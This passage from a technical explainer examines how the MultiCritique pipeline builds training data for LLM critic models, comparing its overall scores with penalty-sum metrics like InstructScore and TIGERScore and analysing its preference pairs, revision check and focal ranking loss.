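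GPT-4's instructions also have a slot where a user can supply broad criteria. GPT-4 must keep these, add narrower criteria under them and avoid contradicting them. The team left the slot empty when they tested their critics.

GPT-4 then writes the reference response. In a preliminary test, references written with the criteria had an average reward-model score of 0.54, compared with 0.45 without them, so the criteria seem to help a little. But the responses the team had selected as high quality averaged 1.69, and even the medium ones averaged 0.70. The samples were different, so the scores may not be strictly comparable. If they are, many responses in the dataset were better than the reference by the reward model's measure.

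For maths and code, the team left the reference empty because in early tests references made the critiques of these answers less varied. This is surprising, because the Alibaba team found references most useful for questions with a definite answer. One reason to omit references is that GPT-4's solution to a maths problem may be wrong, and a wrong reference could lead every model to make the same false criticism. Known correct answers would avoid this problem. The team used exact answers to check maths later, but apparently didn't give them to the models that wrote the critiques.

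### Numbering the sentences

The last step of preparation is to add sentence tags, such as [S1]. The team split ordinary text at punctuation marks such as full stops, exclamation marks and semicolons. They split code at line breaks, so each tag refers to one line.

Simple rules like these can split a sentence in the wrong place, for example at an abbreviation. This shouldn't matter much, because a unit can cite several tags. The tags can also make a response look odd, especially if it contains code, so the models are told to ignore the tags and judge the original text.

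### Four critiques written separately

GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat and InternLM2-20B-Chat then each critique the response. The team chose these models because they were among the best critics on the CriticEval benchmark in April 2024, though newer models have since outperformed them. Each model uses the query, the criteria, the reference and the tagged response, and lists each flaw it finds as an ACU.

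Two of the four critiquing models, the Qwen and InternLM2 models, are also among the eleven that wrote the responses, so they sometimes critique their own answers. A model may be lenient on its own answers, but the other three can still point out flaws it misses.

The instructions tell a model not to criticise sentences that have no flaws, but they also call for multiple entries and don't explain what to do if the whole response is good. A model that follows them closely will probably criticise something even when the response is good.

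The four models don't see or discuss each other's critiques. In many systems that combine several models, the models debate by reading each other's answers and then revising their own. Lan and colleagues decided against this after a preliminary study in which the models influenced each other's critiques and made them less diverse. If one model wrongly reports an arithmetic error and the others read its critique, they may repeat the mistake, and their agreement will then look like confirmation. A model that was alone in noticing a real flaw may also drop it when no other model mentions it. The team gives no figures from this study, so the size of the effect is unclear.

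### How GPT-4 checks each flaw

GPT-4 then reads all four critiques together and carries out the meta-critique by sorting each ACU into one of seven categories, which human annotators drew up. Each category has a penalty from 0 to 5.

| Category | Meaning | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The flaw is real and the suggestion is helpful | 0 |
| False negative | The sentence doesn't have this flaw | 5 |
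| Wrong criterion | The flaw is real but listed under the wrong criterion, or one that doesn't exist | 2 |
| Wrong severity | The severity label is wrong | 1 |
| Wrong description | The description is unreasonable or inaccurate | 4 |
| Wrong suggestion | The suggested revision is unreasonable or would introduce new errors | 4 |
| Unhelpful suggestion | The suggested revision is reasonable but wouldn't necessarily improve the response | 1 |

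In MultiCritique, a "false negative" is a reported flaw that isn't there, which most people would call a false positive. The name is confusing because a false negative is normally a real problem that a test fails to detect. It only makes sense if "negative" refers to a negative comment.

The order of the penalties is reasonable. A reader who acts on a false flaw will change something that was fine, and a bad suggestion can make a response worse even if the flaw is real. A wrong severity label does less damage because the rest of the entry is still useful. But Lan and colleagues don't explain the exact numbers, such as why a false flaw counts five times as much as a wrong severity label.

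To see how this works, suppose a response to the hotel query reads: "I would leave the room without touching anything [S1]. Then I would phone a friend for advice [S2]." Each of the four models reports one flaw:

- One model points out that [S2] doesn't mention the police. It lists this as a severe flaw under reporting to the authorities. GPT-4 marks the unit as correct, with a penalty of 0.
- Another model makes the same point but labels the flaw minor. The penalty is 1 for wrong severity.
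- A third model also makes this point but lists it under text quality. The penalty is 2 for a wrong criterion.
- The last model objects to [S1] because a guest should stay beside the body. The criteria call for leaving the scene undisturbed, so [S1] is fine and the penalty is 5.

Each critique in this example has one unit, so its total penalty is that unit's penalty. In a longer critique, the units' penalties add up. MultiCritique later uses these totals to choose preference pairs. For the SFT dataset, the categories matter more than the numbers because they help GPT-4 decide which units to keep, correct or leave out.

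None of the categories covers flaws that a critique misses, so the total penalty measures only how much of the critique is wrong, and a very short critique can easily get a low total. If a response has ten flaws, a model that correctly reports one of them gets a total of 0, while a model that finds all ten but gets one severity label wrong gets a total of 1 and is rated the worse critic.

The earlier paper *The Critique of Critique* (2024), by Sun, Li and colleagues, broke critiques into small units of information and scored each critique on precision (how much of what it says is correct) and recall (how much of what it should have said is included). Critiques chosen with these scores led to better revisions. MultiCritique has no recall score, but using four models partly makes up for this, since a flaw that three models miss can still enter the dataset through the fourth. If all four miss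 a flaw, it is unlikely to appear in the final critique.

### How GPT-4 merges the critiques

GPT-4 then writes the final list of ACUs. It must include every unit it judged helpful and combine units from different models that cite the same sentences, keeping the useful details from each. It can repair a faulty unit if the repaired version would add something new, and it may include units whose suggestions are reasonable but unhelpful. In the hotel example, GPT-4 would merge the three complaints about [S2] into one severe flaw under the criterion of reporting to the authorities, and drop the complaint about [S1].

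GPT-4 then adds the summary and the judgement score, which completes the critique that goes into the dataset.

Lan and colleagues present the merged critiques as more diverse than those of any single model, but the difference is small:

| Source of critique | Average number of ACUs | Criteria coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.02 | 2.76 |
| Claude-1-instant | 3.40 | 2.70 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 4.01 | 2.79 |
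| InternLM2-20B | 3.88 | 2.75 |
| Merged critique | 4.08 | 2.84 |

Together, the four models report about 15 flaws per response, but only about 4 remain after merging, so GPT-4 must have combined or rejected most of them. In the team's training experiments, critics trained on the merged critiques did somewhat better than critics trained on any single model's, which suggests that using four models helps. Any benefit must come mainly from a better selection of flaws or more accurate descriptions of them, because the merged list is hardly longer than GPT-4's own.

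### Whether another model could do the checking

GPT-4 performs most of the steps in this pipeline. It writes the task description, the criteria, the reference and one of the four critiques, then checks all four critiques, merges them and scores the response. If GPT-4 misinterprets a query at the start, the other models base their critiques on that error. It also reviews its own ACUs alongside those of the other models and may favour its own.

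To see whether the method depended on GPT-4, the team had Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct redo the checking and merging for 200 samples. They measured how often each model agreed with GPT-4 on whether an ACU was correct, and how closely its final response scores followed GPT-4's.

| Model | Agreement with GPT-4 on ACUs | Rank correlation with GPT-4's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 71% | 0.58 |
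| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 72% | 0.60 |

The figures only partly support Lan and colleagues' conclusion that MultiCritique doesn't critically depend on GPT-4 and that other advanced models could do the checking. They estimate that two models judging at random would agree 50 per cent of the time, so 71 per cent is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Each model disagreed with GPT-4 on more than a quarter of the units. Another model could run the pipeline, but it would produce a noticeably different dataset. The team doesn't report training a critic on such a dataset, so nobody knows whether it would be better or worse.

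The test also can't show which model is right when they disagree. That would require people to judge a sample of the ACUs, and the team doesn't report how often people agreed with GPT-4's choice among the seven categories. They say that meta-critique is much harder than critiquing a response, so when they build preference pairs, they also test whether the preferred critique leads to better revisions. The critiques in the SFT dataset don't get this extra test, so any mistakes GPT-4 makes in checking them become part of what the critic learns.

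### What the critic learns to write

The critic's input is only the query and the response, and it learns to write the crucial information as well as the critique. If Iᵢ is the crucial information for sample i, the SFT loss becomes

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(Iᵢ, Cᵢ | qᵢ, rᵢ),

where N is 32,100, qᵢ is the query, rᵢ is the response and Cᵢ is the final critique. Because a language model writes from left to right, the probability for each sample can be split into two parts:

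log p(Iᵢ, Cᵢ | qᵢ, rᵢ) = log p(Iᵢ | qᵢ, rᵢ) + log p(Cᵢ | qᵢ, rᵢ, Iᵢ).

The first term on the right trains the critic to work out what the user wants, write suitable criteria and draft a reference. The second term trains it to write a critique that takes these three things into account.

Unlike Prometheus, the trained critic doesn't need anyone to supply criteria or a reference answer, but it is slower because it writes much more text for each response.

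During training, every critique follows criteria and a reference that GPT-4 wrote, but in use it follows ones that the critic has just written itself. The critic, which has 7 billion parameters, will write worse references than GPT-4, especially for difficult questions, and may then criticise a correct response for differing from a wrong reference.

In most of the training examples, these parts appear as separate turns in a conversation. The user's side asks for the task description, then the criteria, then the reference and so on, and the critic answers each request. In the other 5 per cent, a single prompt replaces the series of requests. The team included these so that the critic could also work from one prompt. They chose the share by trying four values and measuring how well the critic's scores for responses matched human scores on CriticEval:

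| Share of single-turn prompts | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.611 |
| 2.5% | 0.573 |
| 5% | 0.639 |
| 10% | 0.602 |

The results go up and down without a clear pattern, so the advantage of 5 per cent may be partly luck.

The three responses to a query share the same crucial information (the description, criteria and reference), and training goes through the dataset twice. Without an adjustment, the critic would therefore be trained to write each set of criteria six times but each critique only twice, and might start to memorise the criteria. To avoid this, the team counted the crucial information in the loss only one time in six. The other five times, it stays in the text as context, but the critic isn't trained to reproduce it.

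The critic did best with the least repetition. Its rank correlation with human scores was 0.639 when the crucial information counted one time in six, 0.602 when it counted one time in three, 0.570 when it counted two times in three and 0.575 when it counted every time.

### Size and cost

MultiCritique's SFT dataset contains more text than UltraFeedback or the dataset used to train Prometheus, though it has fewer responses than either. Lan and colleagues count 531 million tokens (words or parts of words) in their dataset, compared with 227 million in UltraFeedback and 192 million in Prometheus's. UltraFeedback has 257,000 responses, eight times as many as MultiCritique's dataset, and Prometheus's has 100,000.

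That is about 16,500 tokens per response in MultiCritique, far more than a critique like the Viking one would need. The count probably includes instructions and perhaps some of the intermediate critiques, so it may overstate how much text the critic learns to write. Even so, comparing only the number of responses makes MultiCritique seem to need less data than it does, because each of its examples contains much more to learn from.

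The team paid $9,180 for OpenAI's models and $125.60 for Claude, or about $0.29 per sample. They compare this with the $8 that Wang and colleagues quoted for each human-written critique in Shepherd's dataset. At that price, 32,100 critiques would cost about $257,000, nearly 28 times as much.

The $0.29 doesn't include the cost of running the open models, which wrote most of the responses and two of the four critiques. But $8 is probably too low for a human critique in MultiCritique's format, which requires a set of criteria, a reference response and a list of flaws with five fields each. Shepherd's annotators only wrote comments on a model's answer. The real price difference could therefore be even larger than in the team's figures. This comparison doesn't account for quality, since the $8 paid for an expert's opinion and the $0.29 mostly for GPT-4's.

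## How does a list of flaws become a score?

Each critique in MultiCritique's training set ends with a score that GPT-4 wrote after merging the flaws into one list. Other developers instead give each flaw a penalty and add up the penalties. Unlike a penalty total, which depends only on the list, an overall score also depends on how the critic weighs the flaws against the rest of the response.

### Penalties in translation

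The practice of adding up penalties comes from translation, as does the format. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), error types form a hierarchy, with broad categories such as accuracy, fluency, terminology and style at the top. Each error gets a penalty based on its severity, and the penalties add up to a score for the translation.

*Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two severity levels, as most studies do. A minor error leaves the meaning largely intact, and a major one changes or obscures it. In one of the paper's examples, "south" instead of "southern" is a minor error, and "man" instead of "woman" is a major one.

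### InstructScore

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTSCORE*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to produce this kind of list. It compares a text with a reference and gives the type, location, severity and explanation of each error. Following Freitag and colleagues, it lists at most five errors per sentence. The score is

score = −(number of minor errors) − 5 × (number of major errors),

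so a sentence can score anywhere from 0 to −25.

GPT-4 made the training data by adding errors to correct sentences. For each sentence, it was told how many errors to add, of what type and how severe. It wrote the faulty version, marked each error and explained it. It also paraphrased the original sentence to serve as the reference, so that the model being trained couldn't find errors just by looking for changed words.

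When GPT-4 plants the errors, nobody has to search for them afterwards, but the labels are only right if it plants what it was told to. In the team's published example, GPT-4 was told to add two major errors, one of them grammatical, to a sentence about educational writing. It changed "overwhelming the reader with too much information" to "making the reader bored with too many details". This changes the meaning but adds no grammatical error, and some readers would call it minor.

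The team added another round of training to correct such faults. The model wrote several error lists for each of a set of real outputs, and GPT-4 checked every field. A wrong severity label made one field incorrect, while listing an error that wasn't in the output made all four fields of that entry incorrect. A list of four errors has 16 fields, so one wrong label and one imaginary error would leave 11 correct. The team then trained the model on the best list for each output, which raised human ratings of the lists by 13.7 per cent.

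### TIGERScore

*TIGERScore* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to six tasks: summarisation, translation, turning data into text, long answers to questions, maths and following instructions. Its model doesn't need a reference. For each error, it gives the location, the aspect of quality affected, an explanation with a suggested revision, and a penalty. Each task has three or four aspects, which for following instructions are comprehension, accuracy, informativeness and coherence.

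TIGERScore gives each error a penalty from 0.5 to 5 instead of choosing between two severity labels. The final score is the negative sum of the penalties. It has no lower limit, although the model usually finds fewer than ten errors.

Most of the training data came from more than 50 real systems. When the team generated outputs themselves, they sampled five for each input and favoured those that an automatic metric rated lower, because these probably contained more errors. GPT-4 then listed the errors using a reference. To cover rarer kinds of error, GPT-4 also wrote deliberately faulty outputs.

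Simple rules removed about 35 per cent of the examples, including those with locations that didn't match the text, implausible severities or explanations that relied on the reference. GPT-4 then filtered out about 15 per cent more, which left 42,484. The team trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the model, starting from Llama 2.

Human reviewers found 70.8 per cent of TIGERScore's explanations accurate. An inaccurate entry does more harm here than in a critique with a separate score, because its penalty directly changes the total. On CriticEval, Lan and colleagues found almost no correlation between TIGERScore's scores and human scores.

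### MultiCritique's overall score

MultiCritique's judgement score has five bands:

| Score | Quality of the response | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to below 3 | Very low | Numerous severe flaws, along with others, including some under important criteria |
| 3 to below 5 | Low, and hardly does what the user asked | Many flaws, perhaps including a small number of severe ones |
| 5 to below 7 | Moderate, and somewhat addresses the query | A few flaws, perhaps including a small number of severe ones |
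| 7 to below 9 | About the same as the reference, which scores around 8 | Not specified |
| 9 to 10 | Better than the reference, and answers the query perfectly | Not specified |

No formula connects the severity labels to the score. GPT-4's instructions add only that more flaws should lower the score within a band, and that a response worse than the reference should score lower than the reference. The penalties from the meta-critique aren't part of the score, because they measure mistakes in the critiques, not in the response.

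The two upper bands depend entirely on the reference. The training data has no reference for maths and code, so GPT-4 had to decide which responses deserved an 8 without one. For other queries, the trained critic writes its own reference, so the standard for an 8 varies with how well the critic can answer the query.

Written bands give a developer a natural cut-off. On CriticBench, a benchmark in which every response is either correct or incorrect, Lan and colleagues count a score of 7 or more as a verdict of "correct". A cut-off for a penalty total is harder to choose, because −6 may be poor for a one-sentence response and good for a ten-page one.

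### One response scored both ways

Suppose a user asks how to hard-boil eggs and how long they keep. The response reads: "Lower the eggs into boiling water and cook them for three minutes [S1]. Put them in a bowl of water [S2]. They keep for a weak in the fridge [S3]."

A critic finds three flaws. Three minutes is far too short for a hard yolk, the response doesn't specify cold water, and "weak" should be "week". The labels and penalties might be as follows:

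| Flaw | MultiCritique's label | InstructScore's penalty | TIGERScore's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking time too short [S1] | Severe | −5 | −5 |
| Cold water not specified [S2] | Minor | −1 | −1 |
| Spelling mistake [S3] | Negligible | −1 | −0.5 |
| Total | None | −7 | −6.5 |

The totals are simple arithmetic, so a person who thinks the complaint about cold water is too fussy can delete it, which raises InstructScore's total to −6.

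Two of MultiCritique's score bands fit the response. It has only a few flaws, one of them severe, which matches the description for 5 to 7. But a user who follows it won't get hard-boiled eggs, which suggests 3 to 5, so either a 4 or a 6 would be defensible. If the critic gives a 4 and someone then deletes the complaint about cold water, the score stays at 4, and nobody can tell how much that complaint contributed. The same is true of the 6.2 for the Viking response.

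### Where the scores diverge

Length affects a penalty total more than it should. Suppose a 40-sentence guide to boiling eggs has correct times, advice on peeling and storage, and eight minor errors. With InstructScore's penalties it scores −8, which is worse than the −7 for the response that leaves the yolks runny. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the length of a text affects how many errors their model detects. Dividing by the number of sentences would put the two responses in the right order, at −0.2 and about −2.3, but it would also reward padding. An overall score avoids the problem if the critic gives the guide a 7 or an 8 for answering the question about as well as the reference.

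The total also depends on how the critic divides up a problem. Dang and colleagues describe a clumsy German translation where annotators marked the whole sentence as one error, while the researchers' model split it into four parts and marked each as an error. Although both marked the same faulty text, InstructScore's formula would give −5 for the annotators' version and −20 for the model's if every error were major.

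Conversely, penalty totals can understate a single fatal flaw. Suppose a response about a medicine is accurate and well written except that it recommends ten times the safe dose. InstructScore and TIGERScore both subtract at most 5 points for one error, so the response scores −5. In InstructScore, a harmless response with five minor errors gets the same score. Some translation researchers use a third severity level, critical, for the worst errors, but most studies merge it with major, according to Dang and colleagues.

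A critic can set the overall score as low as it thinks the flaw deserves, but MultiCritique's definitions don't clearly call for a very low score. The lowest band requires numerous severe flaws, and a response with a small number of them could score anywhere from 3 to 7. A critic that followed the wording closely might give the dangerous medical advice a 5.

Omissions are hard to record in any format that ties each flaw to a location. Dang and colleagues instruct their model to look for omissions, but it has to report each error by copying the exact words from the translation. If the translation leaves out a phrase, there are no words to copy, so the model has to mark something nearby or ignore the omission. Dang and colleagues report results for 15 types of error that occur more than ten times in a set of English–German translations, and omission isn't one of them.

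MultiCritique's critic has to attach an omission to a sentence where the missing material could have gone. In the egg example, if the response had left out how long the eggs keep, one critic might have cited [S2] and another [S1] and [S2] together. A program that matched flaws by location could then count the one omission as two flaws and subtract two penalties. The exact location matters less for an overall score, because the critic can compare the response with the criteria and the reference and find that half of the question is unanswered.

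An overall score can also reflect problems that the critic didn't list, which a penalty total can't do, but this makes the score harder to check. Lan and colleagues don't report how closely MultiCritique's scores follow the number and severity of the listed flaws, so it isn't clear how far the list explains the score.

### How reliable are severity labels?

Severity labels matter most when the score is a sum of penalties. In InstructScore, changing one label from minor to major lowers the score by 4. In MultiCritique, a wrong label has no fixed effect on the score, but it may still mislead a reader about which flaw to fix first.

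Lan and colleagues made a preliminary check of MultiCritique's labels on 200 instances. Three people independently assigned severities, and their average agreement with the system was 0.77, compared with 0.25 for random choice among four labels. When the team repeated the process 64 times, label consistency was 0.86. Agreement among the four critiquing models was 0.78, about the same as the agreement with people.

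These results are encouraging, but the chance level of 0.25 assumes that all four labels are equally common. If people and models both labelled 70 per cent of flaws as moderate and used each of the other labels for 10 per cent, they would agree 52 per cent of the time by chance, and 0.77 would be less impressive. Lan and colleagues don't give the distribution of the labels. They also don't say how often the three people agreed with one another, so it is hard to know whether 0.77 is close to the best that a model could achieve.

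*FEANEL* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, which uses 500 essays by primary school pupils aged 9 to 11 and 500 by secondary school pupils learning English. Experienced English teachers made 8,676 corrections, changing as little as possible. For each correction, they recorded the type of error, an explanation, and a severity from 1 to 5 based on how much the error affects the structure and meaning of the sentence.

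One pupil wrote that a shop's clothes "is very check now", meaning "are very cheap now". The experts gave this error a 4, as did GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 gave it a 3.

The models in this test received the corrected essay and the list of changes, so they had to label the errors but not find them. They were off by an average of 0.80 points for the primary essays and 0.73 for the secondary ones. That is fairly large for a five-point scale, since a model that always answered 3 would be off by at most 2.

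Ye and colleagues then gave the models a definition and an example of each error type and severity level. The models' average accuracy in naming the type of error rose from 63 to 67 per cent for the primary essays and from 68 to 71 per cent for the secondary ones. But their severity ratings became slightly worse on average, with rating errors of 0.86 and 0.77 respectively. The effect on severity ratings differed greatly between models. Llama 3.3's rating error on the primary essays fell from 0.95 to 0.73, while Grok 3's rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

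Other English teachers, who hadn't worked on the dataset or been trained for the task, rated a sample of 500 errors from each group. They were off by 0.99 points for the primary essays and 0.72 for the secondary ones. The comparison with the models isn't exact, because the models rated the full set, but the teachers did no better than the average model at rating severity. They were clearly better at naming the type of error. This suggests that severity depends partly on conventions that the original experts shared. Newer models than those in the study, which are now more than a year old, would face the same problem, because a model can't match a convention that its instructions don't fully explain.

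### How reliably can models locate errors?

A penalty total also depends on finding the right errors. Translation researchers have recently tested this by comparing the words a model marks as errors with those human annotators marked. Precision is the share of the model's marks that match the annotators', and recall is the share of the annotators' marks that the model finds. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

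Dang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to divide a translation into units of about five words, look for errors in each unit and then label each error as minor or major. The model first learned from annotated translations without written reasoning. It then learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with rewards for marking the right text and choosing the right severity.

They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several specialised systems on test sets from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The measures in the table also account for severity.

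| Language pair | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | GPT-5.5 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Chinese to English | Dang and colleagues' model | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| English to German | GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| English to German | Dang and colleagues' model | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

GPT-5.5 found most of the errors that annotators had marked in both language pairs, but it also marked a lot of other text. If each error it marked carried a penalty, many translations would score far lower than they did with the annotators. The trained model was more selective but missed well over half of the annotators' marked errors. It scored only slightly higher than the best specialised system on Chinese to English, with an F1 of 0.29 against 0.28, and both scored 0.26 on English to German.

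Some of the disagreement comes from the annotators themselves. Dang and colleagues cite a WMT 2025 check in which a second group of people annotated the same translations as the first. Measured against the first group, their F1 ranged from 0.12 for English to Japanese to 0.35 for Czech to German. Dang and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining improvement may come from matching individual annotators' preferences. Some of GPT-5.5's unmatched errors may therefore be real ones that the annotators overlooked or chose not to mark. This doesn't show that the model is better than a person, because the human and model scores come from different translations and mostly different language pairs.

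The number of errors a model finds also depends on how many kinds it is told to look for. In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models different selections of MQM's error types. With longer lists, the models found more of the errors annotators had marked but also reported many more false ones. The best length varied from one translation to the next.

The team therefore trained a separate component to choose the list. It first sets aside translations that probably have no errors. For the rest, it selects up to three broad categories and starts with a short list of types, which it extends only if the translation seems to need it. With this method, the larger model found nearly 70 per cent of the words that annotators had marked in Chinese-to-English translations, with an F1 of 0.34. This implies a precision of about 0.22, so the annotators had still not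 marked most of the words that the model did.

MultiCritique's critic writes up to 15 narrow criteria for each query, and nobody has tested whether a longer set leads it to report more false flaws. If it does, a score computed by adding up penalties would fall just because the critic had written more criteria. The overall score would be less directly affected, but the critic writes it after listing the flaws, so many doubtful ones could still lower it.

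## How does a critic learn to tell better critiques from worse ones?

Supervised fine-tuning gives a critic examples to copy but no worse critiques to compare them with. Preference pairs provide that comparison, but developers first need a way to decide which critique in a pair is better. Lan and colleagues compare the mistakes in the two critiques, then test the result by having other models revise the response. Other developers check whether a critique's verdict matches a human label.

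### Why imitation falls short

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem with training a judge only to imitate correct judgements. Its example is Con-J, a judge that compares two answers, writes a rationale and names the better one. For one question, the right judgement may be that answer 1 has logical errors and answer 2 is better. For another, it may be the same sentence with the numbers swapped. The two judgements share almost all their words, so a model can get good at imitating them without learning to work out which answer has the errors.

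The team tested this with a general 7-billion-parameter model, which wrote several judgements of each pair of answers. They trained one version by SFT on only the correct judgements and another, mainly by DPO, on pairs of correct and incorrect judgements. The table shows how often each version picked the better answer; guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Training | Text creation | Maths | Code |
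|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| SFT on correct judgements | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| DPO on correct and incorrect judgements | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

The comparison is not quite a fair test of imitation, because the model was copying its own judgements rather than a better judge's. SFT did much more in MultiCritique, where the critic learned from the merged critiques of stronger models. On CriticEval, GPT-4 scored the model's critiques at an average of 3.73 out of 10 before SFT and 5.71 after it. Lan and colleagues added the second stage to improve on this.

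### How MultiCritique pairs critiques

The team builds the pairs from labels it already had from SFT, for which GPT-4 sorted every ACU in the four models' critiques into categories with set penalties. The team adds up the penalties in each critique. Two critiques of the same response form a pair if their totals differ by more than 5, and the one with the lower total is preferred.

Take the response about hard-boiling eggs from the previous section. It recommends cooking them for three minutes [S1], putting them in a bowl of water [S2] and keeping them for up to a "weak" in the fridge [S3]. Suppose that two models critique it as follows:

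| Critique | What the ACU reports | GPT-4's category | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three minutes is too short [S1] | Correct | 0 |
| A | The water should be cold, labelled severe [S2] | Wrong severity | 1 |
| A | "Weak" should be "week" [S3] | Correct | 0 |
| A | There is no advice on peeling [S2] | Unhelpful suggestion | 1 |
| B | A week is too long to keep boiled eggs [S3] | False flaw | 5 |
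| B | Three minutes is too long [S1] | Wrong description | 4 |
| B | "Weak" should be "week" [S3] | Correct | 0 |

Critique A has a total of 2 and critique B has a total of 9. The difference is 7, so they form a pair, with A preferred. If B's total had been 7, the difference would have been exactly 5 and the team wouldn't have used the pair.

According to the 2024 version of the paper, GPT-4's merged critique also enters the comparison, with a total of 0. This makes five critiques per response and up to ten pairs. The 0 is an assumption, since GPT-4 doesn't check the merged critique as it does the other four. Because 0 is the lowest possible total, the merged critique can never be the rejected one. A reward model trained on these pairs could therefore learn to favour the style of GPT-4's merged critiques, whether or not their content is better.

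*FairJudge* (2026) takes the preferred judgement in every pair from a stronger teacher model, and the rejected one from the judge in training or a weaker model. This takes few resources, but it relies on a similar assumption, that the teacher is always right.

### Where the penalty rule goes wrong

The rule adds no penalty points for a missed flaw, so it can rank the worse of two critiques higher. Suppose critique C of the egg response reports only the spelling mistake, for a total of 0. Critique D reports the short cooking time, the missing word "cold" and the spelling mistake, but it labels the missing word severe (1 point) and wrongly objects to keeping the eggs for a week (5 points). Its total is 6, so C becomes the preferred critique, even though someone who followed C would correct only the spelling and the eggs would still be runny.

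Summing penalties also puts long critiques at a disadvantage. If two critics both average one penalty point per ACU, a critique with three ACUs will total about 3 points and one with ten will total about 10. The two would form a pair with the shorter critique preferred, even though its ACUs are no more accurate. Averaging the penalties would fix this, but a critic could then improve its average by adding trivial complaints that are hard to dispute.

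Two things limit the effect of this bias. The four models average between 3.4 and 4.0 ACUs per critique, so most critiques of the same response probably don't differ greatly in length. The merged critique is also slightly longer on average than the others and is preferred in every pair that includes it, which works against the bias.

### The revision check

The team guards against GPT-4's mistakes in categorising the ACUs mainly by testing each pair through revising the response. The test also gives some protection against missed flaws, which the team doesn't discuss.

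To test a pair of critiques, the team has four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters revise the response. Each model writes eight revisions from each critique, making 32 per critique. The reward model that sorted the original responses by quality then scores the revisions, and the team keeps the pair only if revisions based on the preferred critique score higher on average. For maths, the team checks whether the revised answers are exactly right instead of using the reward model.

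In the example above, most revisions based on critique C would probably keep the three-minute cooking time, while those based on D would correct it. D's revisions should therefore score higher, and the team would drop the pair rather than reverse it. The critic would then not learn the wrong preference, but it wouldn't learn that D was better either.

The check can remove many wrongly ordered pairs even if it is fairly unreliable. Suppose 70 of 100 pairs are in the right order, and the revisions identify the better critique 70 per cent of the time. The check would keep 49 of the 70 correct pairs and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, raising the share in the right order from 70 to about 84 per cent. It would also discard 21 correct pairs.

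Lan and colleagues don't report how accurate the check is. It has no minimum margin, so it keeps a pair even if the average scores differ only slightly. In a preliminary test with a similar setup, revising responses raised their average score from −0.11 to 0.085 at best, a small change compared with the gap of about 2 points between the low- and medium-quality responses in the dataset. Two critiques of the same response may often lead to revisions with nearly equal scores, in which case some pairs will pass the check by chance.

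The result also depends on the models that make the revisions. A model may correct the cooking time unprompted, which would hide C's omission. It may also ignore a false complaint, which would hide D's mistake. Using four models reduces the effect of any one model's tendencies, but all four are small and may have some tendencies in common.

The reward model is another weak point. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy may vary between tasks, and they had already found it unreliable for maths and code when choosing responses. Checking against exact answers solves this for maths. The paper doesn't mention a substitute for code, such as running the revised programs, so the reward model apparently scored those revisions.

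After the check, 19,700 pairs remain, or about 0.6 per response. The team doesn't say how many pairs failed. They describe the method as free of human annotation, and nobody labelled critiques for it. Human judgements probably still influence it indirectly, because it uses known answers to maths problems and reward models typically learn from human comparisons of responses.

### The focal ranking loss

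The team then trains a second reward model, this time to grade critiques. It starts from a general model with 7 billion parameters and goes through the pairs once. As in the basic method described earlier, it gives each critique a number, and P = σ(r₊ − r₋) is its predicted probability that the preferred critique is better. The quantity to lower for each pair is

L = −(1 − 2 max(0, P − ½))² log P.

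When P is 0.5 or less, the part in brackets equals 1 and the loss is the ordinary −log P. Once the reward model favours the right critique, the bracket shrinks and the loss falls much faster than usual:

| P | Ordinary loss | Focal ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

For example, at P = 0.75 the bracket is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Its square is 0.25, and 0.25 × 0.29 is about 0.07.

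Pairs that the reward model already ranks confidently in the right order therefore have almost no further effect, and training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. In Themis's preference training, by contrast, the margin makes pairs with very different ratings continue to affect training. The loss here uses only the order of the critiques, so a difference of 6 penalty points counts the same as a difference of 20.

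Concentrating on difficult pairs has a drawback when some labels are wrong. A good reward model should rank a mislabeled pair in the opposite order to its label, but the focal loss counts this as an error and keeps the pair at full weight while the weights of correctly labeled pairs shrink. This may make MultiCritique more sensitive to mislabeled pairs, which would make the revision check more valuable.

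### Reinforcement learning on the list of flaws

Finally, the team trained the SFT critic with PPO, using this reward model's grades. This took 48 GPUs, compared with 16 for SFT.

Much of the detail from GPT-4's checking is lost by this point. GPT-4 assessed every ACU separately, but the team added up the assessments for each critique and recorded only which of the two critiques had the lower total. The reward model therefore learns to grade a critique as a whole. If a critique has three good ACUs and one false one, its grade doesn't directly show which ACU to avoid, so the critic has to learn that gradually from many examples.

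The pairs contain only the lists of ACUs, without the summary or the judgement score, so any improvement in scoring has to come indirectly. In the 2024 version, the team says the summary and score are easy to write once the list exists. That is doubtful for the score, since the egg response fits the descriptions of two score bands and could reasonably get a 4 or a 6.

PPO raised GPT-4's average rating of the critiques on CriticEval from 5.71 to 6.07. The gains were much larger for maths than for code. Ratings for critiques of maths solutions rose from 4.64 to 5.70 when the solutions were written out in steps, and from 5.21 to 6.21 when they were written as programs. For coding tasks, ratings rose only from 4.72 to 4.87 with execution results and fell from 5.56 to 5.33 without them.

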